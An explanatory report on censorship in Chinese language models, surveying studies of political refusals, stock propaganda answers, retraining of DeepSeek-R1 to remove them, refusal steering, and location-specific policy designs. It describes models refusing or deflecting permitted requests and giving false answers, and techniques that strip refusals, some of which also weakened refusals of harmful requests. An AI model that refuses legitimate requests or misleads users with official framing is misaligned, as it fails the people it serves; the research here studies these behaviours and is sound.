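A developer also has reasons to aim well above the minimum. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% will pass a test of 300 randomly chosen questions only about 57% of the time, compared with about 98% of the time at a true rate of 97%. The company writes its own question banks, and the standard does not require it to keep training and test questions separate. A model trained on the test questions could therefore pass, but officials may ask different ones. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, cites a Carnegie Endowment report that teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, focused heavily on politically sensitive questions when they audited models.

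The published standards do not name any forbidden event or person, so developers have to guess where the limits are. Wrongly refusing a question has little consequence as long as the model refuses fewer than 5% of the questions in the permitted bank, but one forbidden answer could bring an official complaint. Developers therefore have an incentive to restrict broadly, even though the standards require a model to answer everything that is not obviously extreme or designed to obtain illegal content.

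### The rules in late 2026

The Interim Measures are still in force. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that use a filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. In September and October, providers filed 133 services, including three that run on phones.

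China still has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes separate measures for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, content labels, ethics and humanlike AI companions. The Cybersecurity Law gained its first article on AI on 1 January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). The provision supports AI development and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring.

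The same amendment's penalties affect chatbots more directly, because the Interim Measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law and other laws to punish violations. China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development* reports higher fines, and suspension, closure or loss of a business licence for serious offences. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, mainly because of requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

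Private lawsuits follow a different standard. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider is liable for harm caused by its generative AI software only if the provider was at fault.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply the technical standards. In a note to its translation of the national standard, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the more demanding parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. But officials have made companies change their systems. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive content.

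### Refusals and false answers on 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Most dated from 2023, but DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o represented 2025. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

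When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with between 6% and 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the GPT models, so high refusal rates do not always accompany high rates of false answers. One Chinese model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps cyberspace clean, without mentioning that China blocks foreign websites. A third identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

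These figures probably leave out much of the steering. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and as inaccurate only if it left out the key facts. An answer that gave the facts in the government's framing would have counted as neither.

Restrictions can also affect harmless questions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest that nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

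### Censored training text as an explanation

Censorship of the Chinese text used in training seems to explain at most part of why Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. If it were the main cause, asking in English should make much of the difference disappear. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training text or language has some effect, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

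Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that the Chinese government allows people to discuss. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank. This is good evidence that the Chinese models are not just technically weaker or more cautious about everything. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training text, because the researchers chose these subjects partly by confirming that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. The Chinese models would therefore have seen more text about them too.

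The refusals are another reason to suspect deliberate training. A model that lacks information about a subject usually answers anyway and gets it wrong, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did with health questions. Calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist could be such a mistake. A refusal is more likely to come from examples of refusal in post-training, or from blocking software around the model. Pan and Xu could not tell which, because they used the companies' APIs and did not run the models themselves.

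Release dates are weaker evidence of regulation's effect. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. The American models changed little over the same period. But this comparison depends on a single early model, from an academic group that may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the refusals. To show that, researchers would need to compare something like two versions of the same model, only one of them prepared for filing in China.

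### Petitions in China and elsewhere

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined the political logic more closely by changing one feature of a request at a time. In each request, an ordinary citizen asked for help with a lawful, peaceful activity concerning a policy such as the minimum wage or press registration. The researchers set the same request in Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy, or fictional cities. Half the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Half asked for help organizing people, such as for a petition or strike, and the other half asked for help with research or writing that one person could do alone.

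Refusals in English depended heavily on the country:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers moved the request to China, Kimi declined and directed the user to official channels. The two requests differed only in the places and the government they named, so general caution about petitions cannot explain the refusal.

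The Chinese models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to research or write alone. The table shows their average refusal rates across all three settings:

| Position of the request | Research or writing alone | Organizing people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Organizing raised the refusal rate by about 27 percentage points on average, compared with 15 points for opposing the government. The models refused more than half of the requests to organize support for the government's policy. For nonpolitical activities, such as a library book drive, organizing raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

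This resembles how censors treat Chinese social media. Earlier research, which Liu and colleagues built on, found that censors often leave harsh criticism online but remove posts that could lead to collective action, whatever the posts' politics. A government can learn from complaints about a corrupt official, but any independent crowd might later turn against it. The models are cruder, since they also refused 42% of requests for critical research or writing that involved no organizing. When the researchers asked the Chinese models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of them as non-mobilizing. These three models therefore generally recognize the difference but do not act on it when deciding whether to help.

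None of the 31 listed risks clearly covers a lawful petition supporting the minimum wage, so a model that refuses to help with one arguably violates the rule that it should answer all ordinary questions. But the required bank of permitted questions covers subjects such as history and culture, and need not include requests for help organizing anything. A developer could therefore make a model refuse a broad range of organizing requests and still pass the test for needless refusals.

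When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organizing stayed about the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to about 20. In 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English, the models avoided the task without refusing, for example by recommending official channels. The gap grew when the researchers counted these answers as failures to help, but it remained smaller than in English.

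Several results weaken the case for attributing all of this to Chinese law. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China or organizing, though the effects were weaker. Every real foreign country in the experiment was a democracy, so the results could reflect special protection for China or general caution about protest under a repressive government. In another test, Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but randomly regrouping the eight models produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The evidence that Chinese models treat certain requests differently from others is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are stricter than American models about politics in general.

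### Restrictions inside DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied what they call local censorship, meaning restrictions found in one developer's model but not in comparable models. They took 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. After removing those that other companies' models flagged as unsafe, they kept 10,030 English questions that R1 would not answer properly.

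R1 responded to these questions without its usual written reasoning. It openly refused 2.7% of them and gave a stock statement favourable to China for the other 97.3%. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, its response was that Taiwan has always belonged to China.

The researchers wrote 30 new questions on each topic so that they could compare topics fairly. R1 gave a restricted answer to every question on 66 of the 96 topics. The rate was lower for others, including the Great Leap Forward, at 67%.

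The restrictions carried over to other languages, though unevenly. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 gave restricted answers to 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The team had selected only questions that R1 restricted in English, so the 100% English rate doesn't show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese. The differences between translations may reflect how much of DeepSeek's post-training was in each language. The national standard that took effect later that year calls for test questions in every language a service supports, which gives developers a reason to close such gaps.

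Results from DeepSeek's other models suggest that most of R1's restrictions came from post-training. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave restricted answers to only 13.4% of the same questions. The comparison favours V3 somewhat, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed on. But R1 also gave restricted answers to nearly all the new questions, so the choice of questions can explain only a small part of the difference. V3 evidently had not learned from its corpus to give R1's stock replies to most of these questions.

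DeepSeek also released six smaller distilled models, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. They learned much of R1's skill in mathematics and programming but almost none of its political behaviour. Between 0.15% and 0.30% of each model's answers were restricted, and most of those concerned Tiananmen. DeepSeek probably included few political examples in the distillation data. A model can learn another model's abilities without its political restrictions if the training examples leave politics out.

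It also takes very few examples to transfer the restrictions to another model. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the model gave restricted replies to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% when the researchers replaced R1's stock statements with one fixed refusal. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell.

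The training also affected subjects that the researchers had not targeted. As they added more answers about Taiwan, the model gave more restricted replies on other Chinese political topics, and it increasingly skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. A developer who trains a model on a small set of forbidden questions may therefore restrict far more than the law requires or the company intended.

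## Retraining Chinese models to lift their political restrictions

DeepSeek lets anyone download and adapt R1, and in early 2025 two American companies retrained it to answer the questions it had been avoiding. Their projects directly test whether more post-training can remove a culturally specific output. Both companies got R1 to answer nearly everything, but a retrained model may still answer incorrectly or present correct facts in one government's framing. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and hardly anyone has measured framing systematically.

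### Perplexity's R1 1776

The search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, on 18 February 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how the company made it. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to select 40,000 prompts about them. The prompts came from Perplexity users who had given permission, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The team produced a factual answer to each prompt, with written reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. Because this training used example answers, without comparisons or a reward model, it tests post-training in general rather than RLHF in particular.

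One example question was about the effect of Taiwan's independence on Nvidia's share price. According to eWeek, the original R1 made no financial forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on 1,000 prompts, with people and language models judging whether the answers were evasive or censored. They found censorship in about 85% of the original R1's answers, about 73% of DeepSeek-V3's and none of R1 1776's. Naseh and colleagues, however, found that V3 gave restricted answers to only 13.4% of their questions. The rates evidently depend heavily on the questions and on what the judges count as censorship. R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of R1 on three tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, and about one point lower on a fourth.

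On its download page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The test described there measured how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitized answer. That is good evidence that the model answers questions, but it doesn't establish that the answers are accurate or unbiased.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own version two months later. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe the training data in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*. The team collected keywords on blocked topics, turned them into questions, translated the questions into various languages, and had language models write reasoning and answers, producing about 350,000 examples. The team also added 110,000 safety examples from the open Tulu 3 data to make the model better at declining harmful requests.

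Microsoft then compared the three models on about 3,300 questions in 11 languages about topics that R1 blocks, on tests of general ability, and on 320 harmful requests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's catalogue page, gives the full results, including these:

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction with the answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
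| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

When asked about the pros and cons of population control, the original R1 praised the Chinese government's population policies and mentioned no drawbacks. Both retrained models listed benefits and drawbacks, including forced sterilization and the harm done by China's one-child policy.

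The satisfaction score, assigned by one of Microsoft's internal models, measured whether an answer was relevant to the question, not whether it was accurate or balanced. Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 scored lower because it gave templated answers that were factual but sometimes irrelevant. Microsoft chose both its training questions and the test questions, which probably favoured its own model.

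R1 1776 scored about as well as R1 on mathematics in English but 8 points worse in Chinese, although its training was about politics. Perplexity's published tests had not shown this side effect. MAI-DS-R1 had no such loss, so retraining a model on political questions doesn't have to damage its other abilities.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

Training a model to stop refusing political questions might also make it more willing to help with crimes. R1 1776 fulfilled 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than R1 did, a small increase in an already high rate. MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled 74 fewer than R1. Just over half of that reduction came from copyright requests, such as one for the full lyrics of a song. MAI-DS-R1 also fulfilled 14% of requests about chemical and biological threats, compared with 36% for R1. The extra safety examples appear to have worked, but R1's weak safeguards left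 a lot of room for improvement.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, separated political refusals from safety refusals more clearly in a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, without retraining it. The model went from refusing 92% of politically sensitive questions to refusing 24%, while it still refused 99% of clearly harmful requests. The researchers also counted deflections and answers that followed the government's line as refusals. They had aimed for a refusal rate of 30% to 40% because some of the 340 test questions could be read as incitement.

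The intervention lowered the model's score on engineering questions from 77% to 68%, though most other abilities changed little. It also made two models with 4 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests. One went from refusing 99% of them to refusing 55%, and the other went from 98% to 78%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way, so weakening one kind weakens the others. They did not measure whether the new political answers were true.

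### R1 as the author of its own replacement answers

According to Microsoft's catalogue page, R1 itself generated the reasoning and final answers used to retrain it. If so, R1 already had the knowledge to answer, and DeepSeek's post-training had suppressed that knowledge without erasing it. In Frank's terms, Microsoft changed the routing from a detected topic to a response. This is plausible because R1 answered 31% of the sensitive questions in Microsoft's test before any retraining.

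Hassan and colleagues say that R1 wrote the answers with help from Microsoft's internal models, but they don't say how much each model wrote. Some facts in the training data may therefore have come from models other than R1, so the evidence is weaker than if R1 had written all the answers.

Using R1's answers also limits what retraining can correct. If R1 learned a mistaken date or a one-sided account in pretraining, its replacement answers may repeat it, and fine-tuning on them would reinforce it. Microsoft warns on its page that the new model may retain biases from R1 and its training data.

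In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured how much censored models know. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted a fact as known if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

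The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model initially produced 26% of the facts. It produced 73% after an intervention that taught it nothing about the censored subjects, so much of the missing information must already have been in the model. This result goes further than Frank's experiment on Qwen3-8B, in which the model stopped refusing but invented events. Casademunt and colleagues' models could also identify many of their own false answers, which is hard to explain if they lacked the correct information.

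None of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated false answers. They deliberately chose questions that the larger Qwen3 model often answered falsely, so the initial figure doesn't represent questions about Chinese politics as a whole. The list of facts came from an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a Google model checked it. A fact that American models rarely mention would not be on the list, even if it is well documented.

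### Refusals that returned when Perplexity compressed the model

Companies often quantize a model, rounding its parameters to fewer digits so that it needs less memory. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization brought back political refusals in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The full-precision model answered questions about sensitive topics in English and Chinese, but the 8-bit version refused ten groups of these topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it skipped its reasoning and apologized, as DeepSeek's model does.

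Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was serving the 8-bit version to customers. One of its engineers confirmed this to the researchers, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding the model's parameters adds no information about Chinese politics, so the tendency to refuse must have survived retraining. Perplexity's training had suppressed the refusals so slightly that small rounding errors restored them. A developer who tests one version of a model and releases another can therefore miss such a failure.

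This finding comes from a smaller relative of R1 1776, and studies of the model behind it seem to conflict. Rager and colleagues found many political refusals in the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, while Naseh and colleagues found that the same model gave restricted answers to only 0.15% of their questions. The two teams used different questions and methods, but it is unclear whether that explains so large a difference.

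### What remained in Chinese

Several reports from March 2025 suggested that R1 1776 was much more restricted in Chinese than in English. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found more nuance in most English answers but little change in Chinese ones. In Chinese, the model still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. A developer known as xlr8harder sent models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, and R1 1776 refused many of the Chinese versions, according to TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*.

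Both tests took place before Perplexity fixed its service. The China Media Project used the company's free version, so it may have tested the compressed model. The Taiwan answer is also nearly identical to one of the original R1's stock statements. The reports are therefore weak evidence about the full-precision model.

Microsoft's results give a better idea of how often R1 1776 refuses in Chinese. The model failed to answer only about 30 of the 3,300 questions across 11 languages. If Chinese was one of those languages and had an equal share of about 300 questions, the model answered at least 90% of them, even if every failure was in Chinese. Some of its Chinese answers could still have kept an official framing.

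Some of the remaining difference between languages may have nothing to do with DeepSeek's restrictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, also complied less often with xlr8harder's requests when they were in Chinese. xlr8harder suspects that censored Chinese training text is partly responsible, which fits Waight and colleagues' findings. The translations may also have affected the results, since Claude produced them and xlr8harder could not check them.

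To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask the full-precision model a large set of questions in Chinese and have Chinese-speaking raters judge how its answers are framed as well as count refusals. The China Media Project revisited R1 1776 in June 2025 but called its research on the Chinese answers preliminary.

### Accuracy after retraining

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 restricted questions to R1 1776, which gave no refusals or stock statements. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with ones they had obtained from the original R1 without retraining it. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5%.

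In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, both claims were false. Qin had been an activist since the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not help write it. The original R1 got both points right.

A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning taught R1 1776 the style of a frank answer about a Chinese dissident, and the model filled in typical details where it lacked reliable information. Naseh and colleagues suggest only that post-training may have harmed accuracy. The margin of about 60 to 40 is modest, and language models judged every pair. Still, a reader who took R1 1776's frankness as a sign of accuracy would sometimes be misled, and would find the error about Qin harder to notice than a refusal.

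### The dispute over "uncensored"

China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) argues that lifting refusals leaves most Chinese propaganda in place. What Chinese officials call "public opinion guidance" includes promoting an approved account of events as well as withholding information. When asked about natural disasters in China, for example, R1 treats government figures as infallible and describes the official response as effective and humane. People in China are allowed to discuss disasters, so the subject might never appear on a list of censored topics. Retraining on 300 such topics could leave this framing unchanged.

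A model that answers more freely and presents several views can still repeat an imposed framing. The China Media Project also tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a Californian model trained on R1's output. The model advised keeping an open mind about Taiwan, then said it must remind the user that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory.

Other critics think that Perplexity replaced one bias with another. In *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China*, posted on the model's download page, FICON-Team complained that the model was harsher on China than ChatGPT and that whoever collected the data had apparently not investigated conditions in China. This is one user's untested opinion. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* supports the project but claims less for it than Perplexity does, describing it as an effort to make a model reflect its user's values instead of its developer's.

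Naseh and colleagues' results complicate the accusation that R1 1776 simply adopted an American view. They asked GPT-4.1 whether the original R1's answers or R1 1776's were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's 70% of the time. R1 1776 may have overcorrected, or its factual errors and templated style may have made its answers less similar. The comparison can't show which model is more neutral, because o3-mini-high is an American model.

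*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the idea that R1's censorship hides a neutral model and the idea that the censorship is a fixed part of R1. The evidence supports both points. Retraining changed the answers a great deal, so the censorship isn't fixed. But the retrained model isn't neutral either, because every answer still depends on the pretraining data and on who wrote the new examples.

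### A standard for accuracy and framing

Part of the dispute concerns facts that anyone can check. Evaluators could break each answer into claims and compare them with documents and testimony from several countries, so that no government or model is the sole authority. They would then count how many relevant facts the answer states, omits or contradicts, as Casademunt and colleagues did with their list. R1 1776's claims about Qin Yongmin would fail this test whether the evaluator was in China or the United States.

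Taiwan's status is harder, because an accurate answer has to distinguish fact from a government's position. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a post on the R1 1776 download page, iliang shared an answer in Chinese that called Taiwan a province of China and not an independent country. The model's reasoning included plans both to avoid bias and to conform to the Chinese government's position. Another user replied that nothing in the answer was obviously wrong and quoted US-China joint communiqués.

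The communiqués support only part of the answer. In 1979, the United States recognized the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, but it only "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. A model's answer is accurate if it attributes this position to China, but not if it presents the position as fact or as one the United States shares. Presenting Taiwan's independence as a settled legal fact would also be inaccurate.

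Evaluators who check claims one by one will miss an answer that states only true facts but selects them to flatter a government. To catch such answers, they could ask matching questions about several countries, as Frank did with Tiananmen and the Kent State shootings. If a retrained model described Chinese repression bluntly but excused comparable American conduct, critics would be right to say it had been tuned to another country's view. Neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reported such a comparison.

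Human raters would need to judge the answers in more than one language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that this is feasible at a useful scale. The study asked R1 and an OpenAI model 1,200 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and combined GPT-4o's scores with human annotation. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a test that instead sorted answers into complete, evasive and denied, so an answer that repeated the government's account in full could count as complete.

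Two accurate histories of the one-child policy can give different amounts of space to economic growth and forced abortions, and raters may disagree about the right balance. A developer can publish its rules for striking that balance and show that it applies them to every country, which is more realistic than trying to build a model with no viewpoint.

### Retraining for another government's limits

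A company can also use post-training to replace one country's restrictions with another's. The Indian company Ola appeared to have adapted R1 soon after the model's release. The China Media Project reports that Ola's version answered questions about China that the original refused, but declined to discuss criticism of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Ola's version would have appeared uncensored in a test that covered only Chinese topics.

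Many companies do not retrain R1. The China Media Project found that Nvidia hosted it unchanged, leaving any corrections to the businesses that use it, even though the model insisted that nothing could stop Taiwan's unification with China. Retraining a model of this size is expensive and must be repeated for each new release. DeepSeek replaced R1 with an updated version in May 2025, and the China Media Project found that the new version gave stock answers much more often. MAI-DS-R1 is still based on the January release, and according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on that marketplace has served it since 12 December 2025.

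## Applying different laws in different countries with one model

Ola's version of R1 suited one country's politics and required a separate copy of the model. A company that offers one chatbot in most of the world would rather have a single set of weights (the model's trained parameters) that behaves lawfully everywhere than retrain and test a copy for every country. Preference training alone cannot achieve this, because it teaches a model how to respond to a text, and the legality of the response often depends on where the user is.

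### The missing location

Suppose users in Germany and the United States send a chatbot identically worded requests for a website post arguing that the Holocaust never happened. Publishing the post could be a crime in Germany under section 130(3), and the company that supplied the text would take a legal risk, but in the United States the post is protected speech.

At the RLHF optimum, an answer's probability depends only on the prompt, the starting model and the reward. Users in Berlin and Boston who send the same prompt therefore have the same chance of a refusal. Language is a weak clue to location, since people in both cities write in English and German.

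A developer who doesn't know the location has to choose one response for everybody. Let g be the share of these requests that come from places where the answer is illegal, b the cost of giving an unlawful answer, and a the cost of refusing someone who could lawfully have had one. Refusing everybody is cheaper when

g × b > (1 − g) × a

If 10% of the requests come from Germany, the developer is better off refusing all of them if an unlawful answer would harm it more than nine times as much as a needless refusal. A fine or a national ban could easily do that much harm, so a cautious company would apply the German rule to users in Boston too.

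A service can usually estimate a user's location from an internet address or account details, but the model normally sees neither. If the service adds the country to the prompt, the same question asked in two countries becomes two different prompts, and training can reward a different answer to each. OpenAI already varies GPT-6 Astra's answers by age in a similar way.

### Four designs

Suppose 100 people in Germany and 900 in the United States send the request. The company can choose among four designs. It can train the model to apply one country's rule everywhere, either the strictest country's or that of the company's home country, here the United States. It can also train the model to follow a local policy that the service places in the prompt, or put a filter around a model that would otherwise answer.

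The figures below are based on illustrative error rates. The service gets the location wrong for 3% of users. The policy-following model refuses 95% of the time when its policy forbids the answer and 2% of the time when it doesn't. The filter runs only for users the service places in Germany, and it catches 95% of denials. For the two worldwide rules, the table shows what would happen with perfect training.

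| Design | Unlawful answers in Germany | Lawful requests refused in the US | What a change in the law requires | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | New post-training | The limit remains until someone trains it away |
| Home rule everywhere | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | Nothing, unless home law changes | There is no foreign limit to remove |
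| Supplied local policy | 8 of 100 | 43 of 900 | Editing the policy text | Whoever runs the model writes the policy or leaves it out |
| Filter outside the model | 8 of 100 | 26 of 900 | Changing separate software | The filter stays on the developer's servers |

Location errors cause about three of the eight unlawful answers in the last two rows and all 26 of the filter's needless refusals, and a better model would not fix these mistakes.

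American law permits a company to write the post but doesn't require it to, and many companies would refuse the request everywhere under their own policies. Few users would lose anything of value if the strictest rule applied everywhere. Applying Thailand's lèse-majesté law everywhere is much harder to defend, because then nobody in any country could get a summary of a critical documentary about the Thai king. Some of the refusals the Oversight Board recorded from an Australian internet address had this effect, whatever caused them. Strict rules can also conflict. If two countries each required maps to show a disputed region as its own, no single map would be lawful in both.

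The designs also differ in what users can find out. Under the strictest rule, an American gets a refusal and cannot tell that a German law is the reason. Under the home rule, a German gets the post without a warning that publishing it may be a crime. A model with the local policy in its prompt can name the rule, and a filter can record which rule it applied, but in both cases the company decides what the user sees.

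Companies can combine the designs. They could refuse to help with nerve agents in every country, supply local policies for ordinary speech laws, and add a filter where a single mistake would have serious consequences.

### Training a model to follow a supplied policy

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) tested the supplied-policy design in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. Their framework, CoSA, trains a model to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what it may and may not write, which the service puts in the system prompt. One config was for a game studio that allows bloody fights but not severed limbs. Another was for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that does not allow alcoholic drinks in its books.

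To build the training data, the researchers sorted about 40,000 prompts by eight kinds of risk, such as violence and invasion of privacy. They paired each prompt with several configs, some that allowed its risks and some that didn't. The model was therefore trained on the same request under different rules, which is rare in ordinary safety training.

A scoring system then ranked the answers, with a small penalty for each permitted risk, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for each forbidden risk. A refusal therefore ranked below a permitted answer but above a forbidden one. The researchers used the resulting 122,000 pairs for supervised fine-tuning and then for DPO.

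The success score multiplies an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer obeys the config and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on configs like those in training and on configs covering risks left out of training.

| Setup | Helpful and permitted, familiar configs | Helpful but forbidden, familiar configs | Helpful and permitted, new configs | Helpful but forbidden, new configs |
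|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, no special training | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| CoSA, fine-tuning only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| CoSA, fine-tuning and DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, with the model filtering its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Most of the gain came from answering permitted requests that the original model had refused. Training on example answers alone made the model too willing to answer, and DPO, which also used examples of what to avoid, removed most of the forbidden answers. The fully trained model still gave more than twice as many forbidden answers as the original. This increase could outweigh the gain in helpfulness for a company that fears prosecution.

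For every hundred requests on familiar configs, adding a filter to the trained model blocked 2.2 forbidden answers but also 6.5 good ones. A filter that used GPT-4o's judgements blocked every forbidden answer and no good ones, but this is a theoretical best case because GPT-4o's judgements also defined which answers were forbidden.

Human raters also assessed the model on 200 prompts for five realistic configurations. The model gave helpful, permitted answers to 77% of the prompts and helpful but forbidden answers to 8%. It had particular trouble with requests that were only partly allowed. The law often requires this kind of distinction, for instance between describing Holocaust denial and endorsing it.

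None of the paper's examples is a statute, and a short config can leave out a lot of legal detail. When a prompt asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the model followed the publisher's config by having the character serve juice and tea. But its output misstated the law by claiming that alcohol is prohibited in Arab and Islamic regions, which is untrue of Lebanon and Egypt, among others.

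Zhang and colleagues advise against giving ordinary users direct access to the controllable model, since anyone who can write the config can permit anything. They propose that the developer review each config and then offer a version of the model with the approved text locked in. This protection works only if the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloads them can write their own config.

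### Knowing local rules and applying them

CoSA hands the model its rules. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, asked whether models can apply rules they may already know. They had GPT-4-turbo list customs and laws for the 50 most populous countries and for 493 regions and ethnic groups within them. Other software and human annotators checked the lists. From these rules the researchers wrote 2,342 test questions that call for one of four responses:

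- pointing out the particular rule that the user's plan would break
- listing places where the plan could cause trouble, when the user names no country
- declining to rank one culture's rules above another's
- simply answering, when nothing is wrong

GPT-4-turbo chose the right kind of response only 28.5% of the time, not much better than picking one of the four at random. Its answers mentioned 38% of the relevant rules. When the researchers put the correct rules in the prompt, this rose to 51%, but the model still chose the right kind of response only 33% of the time. Lack of knowledge was therefore only part of the problem, since the model often failed to use rules it had been given.

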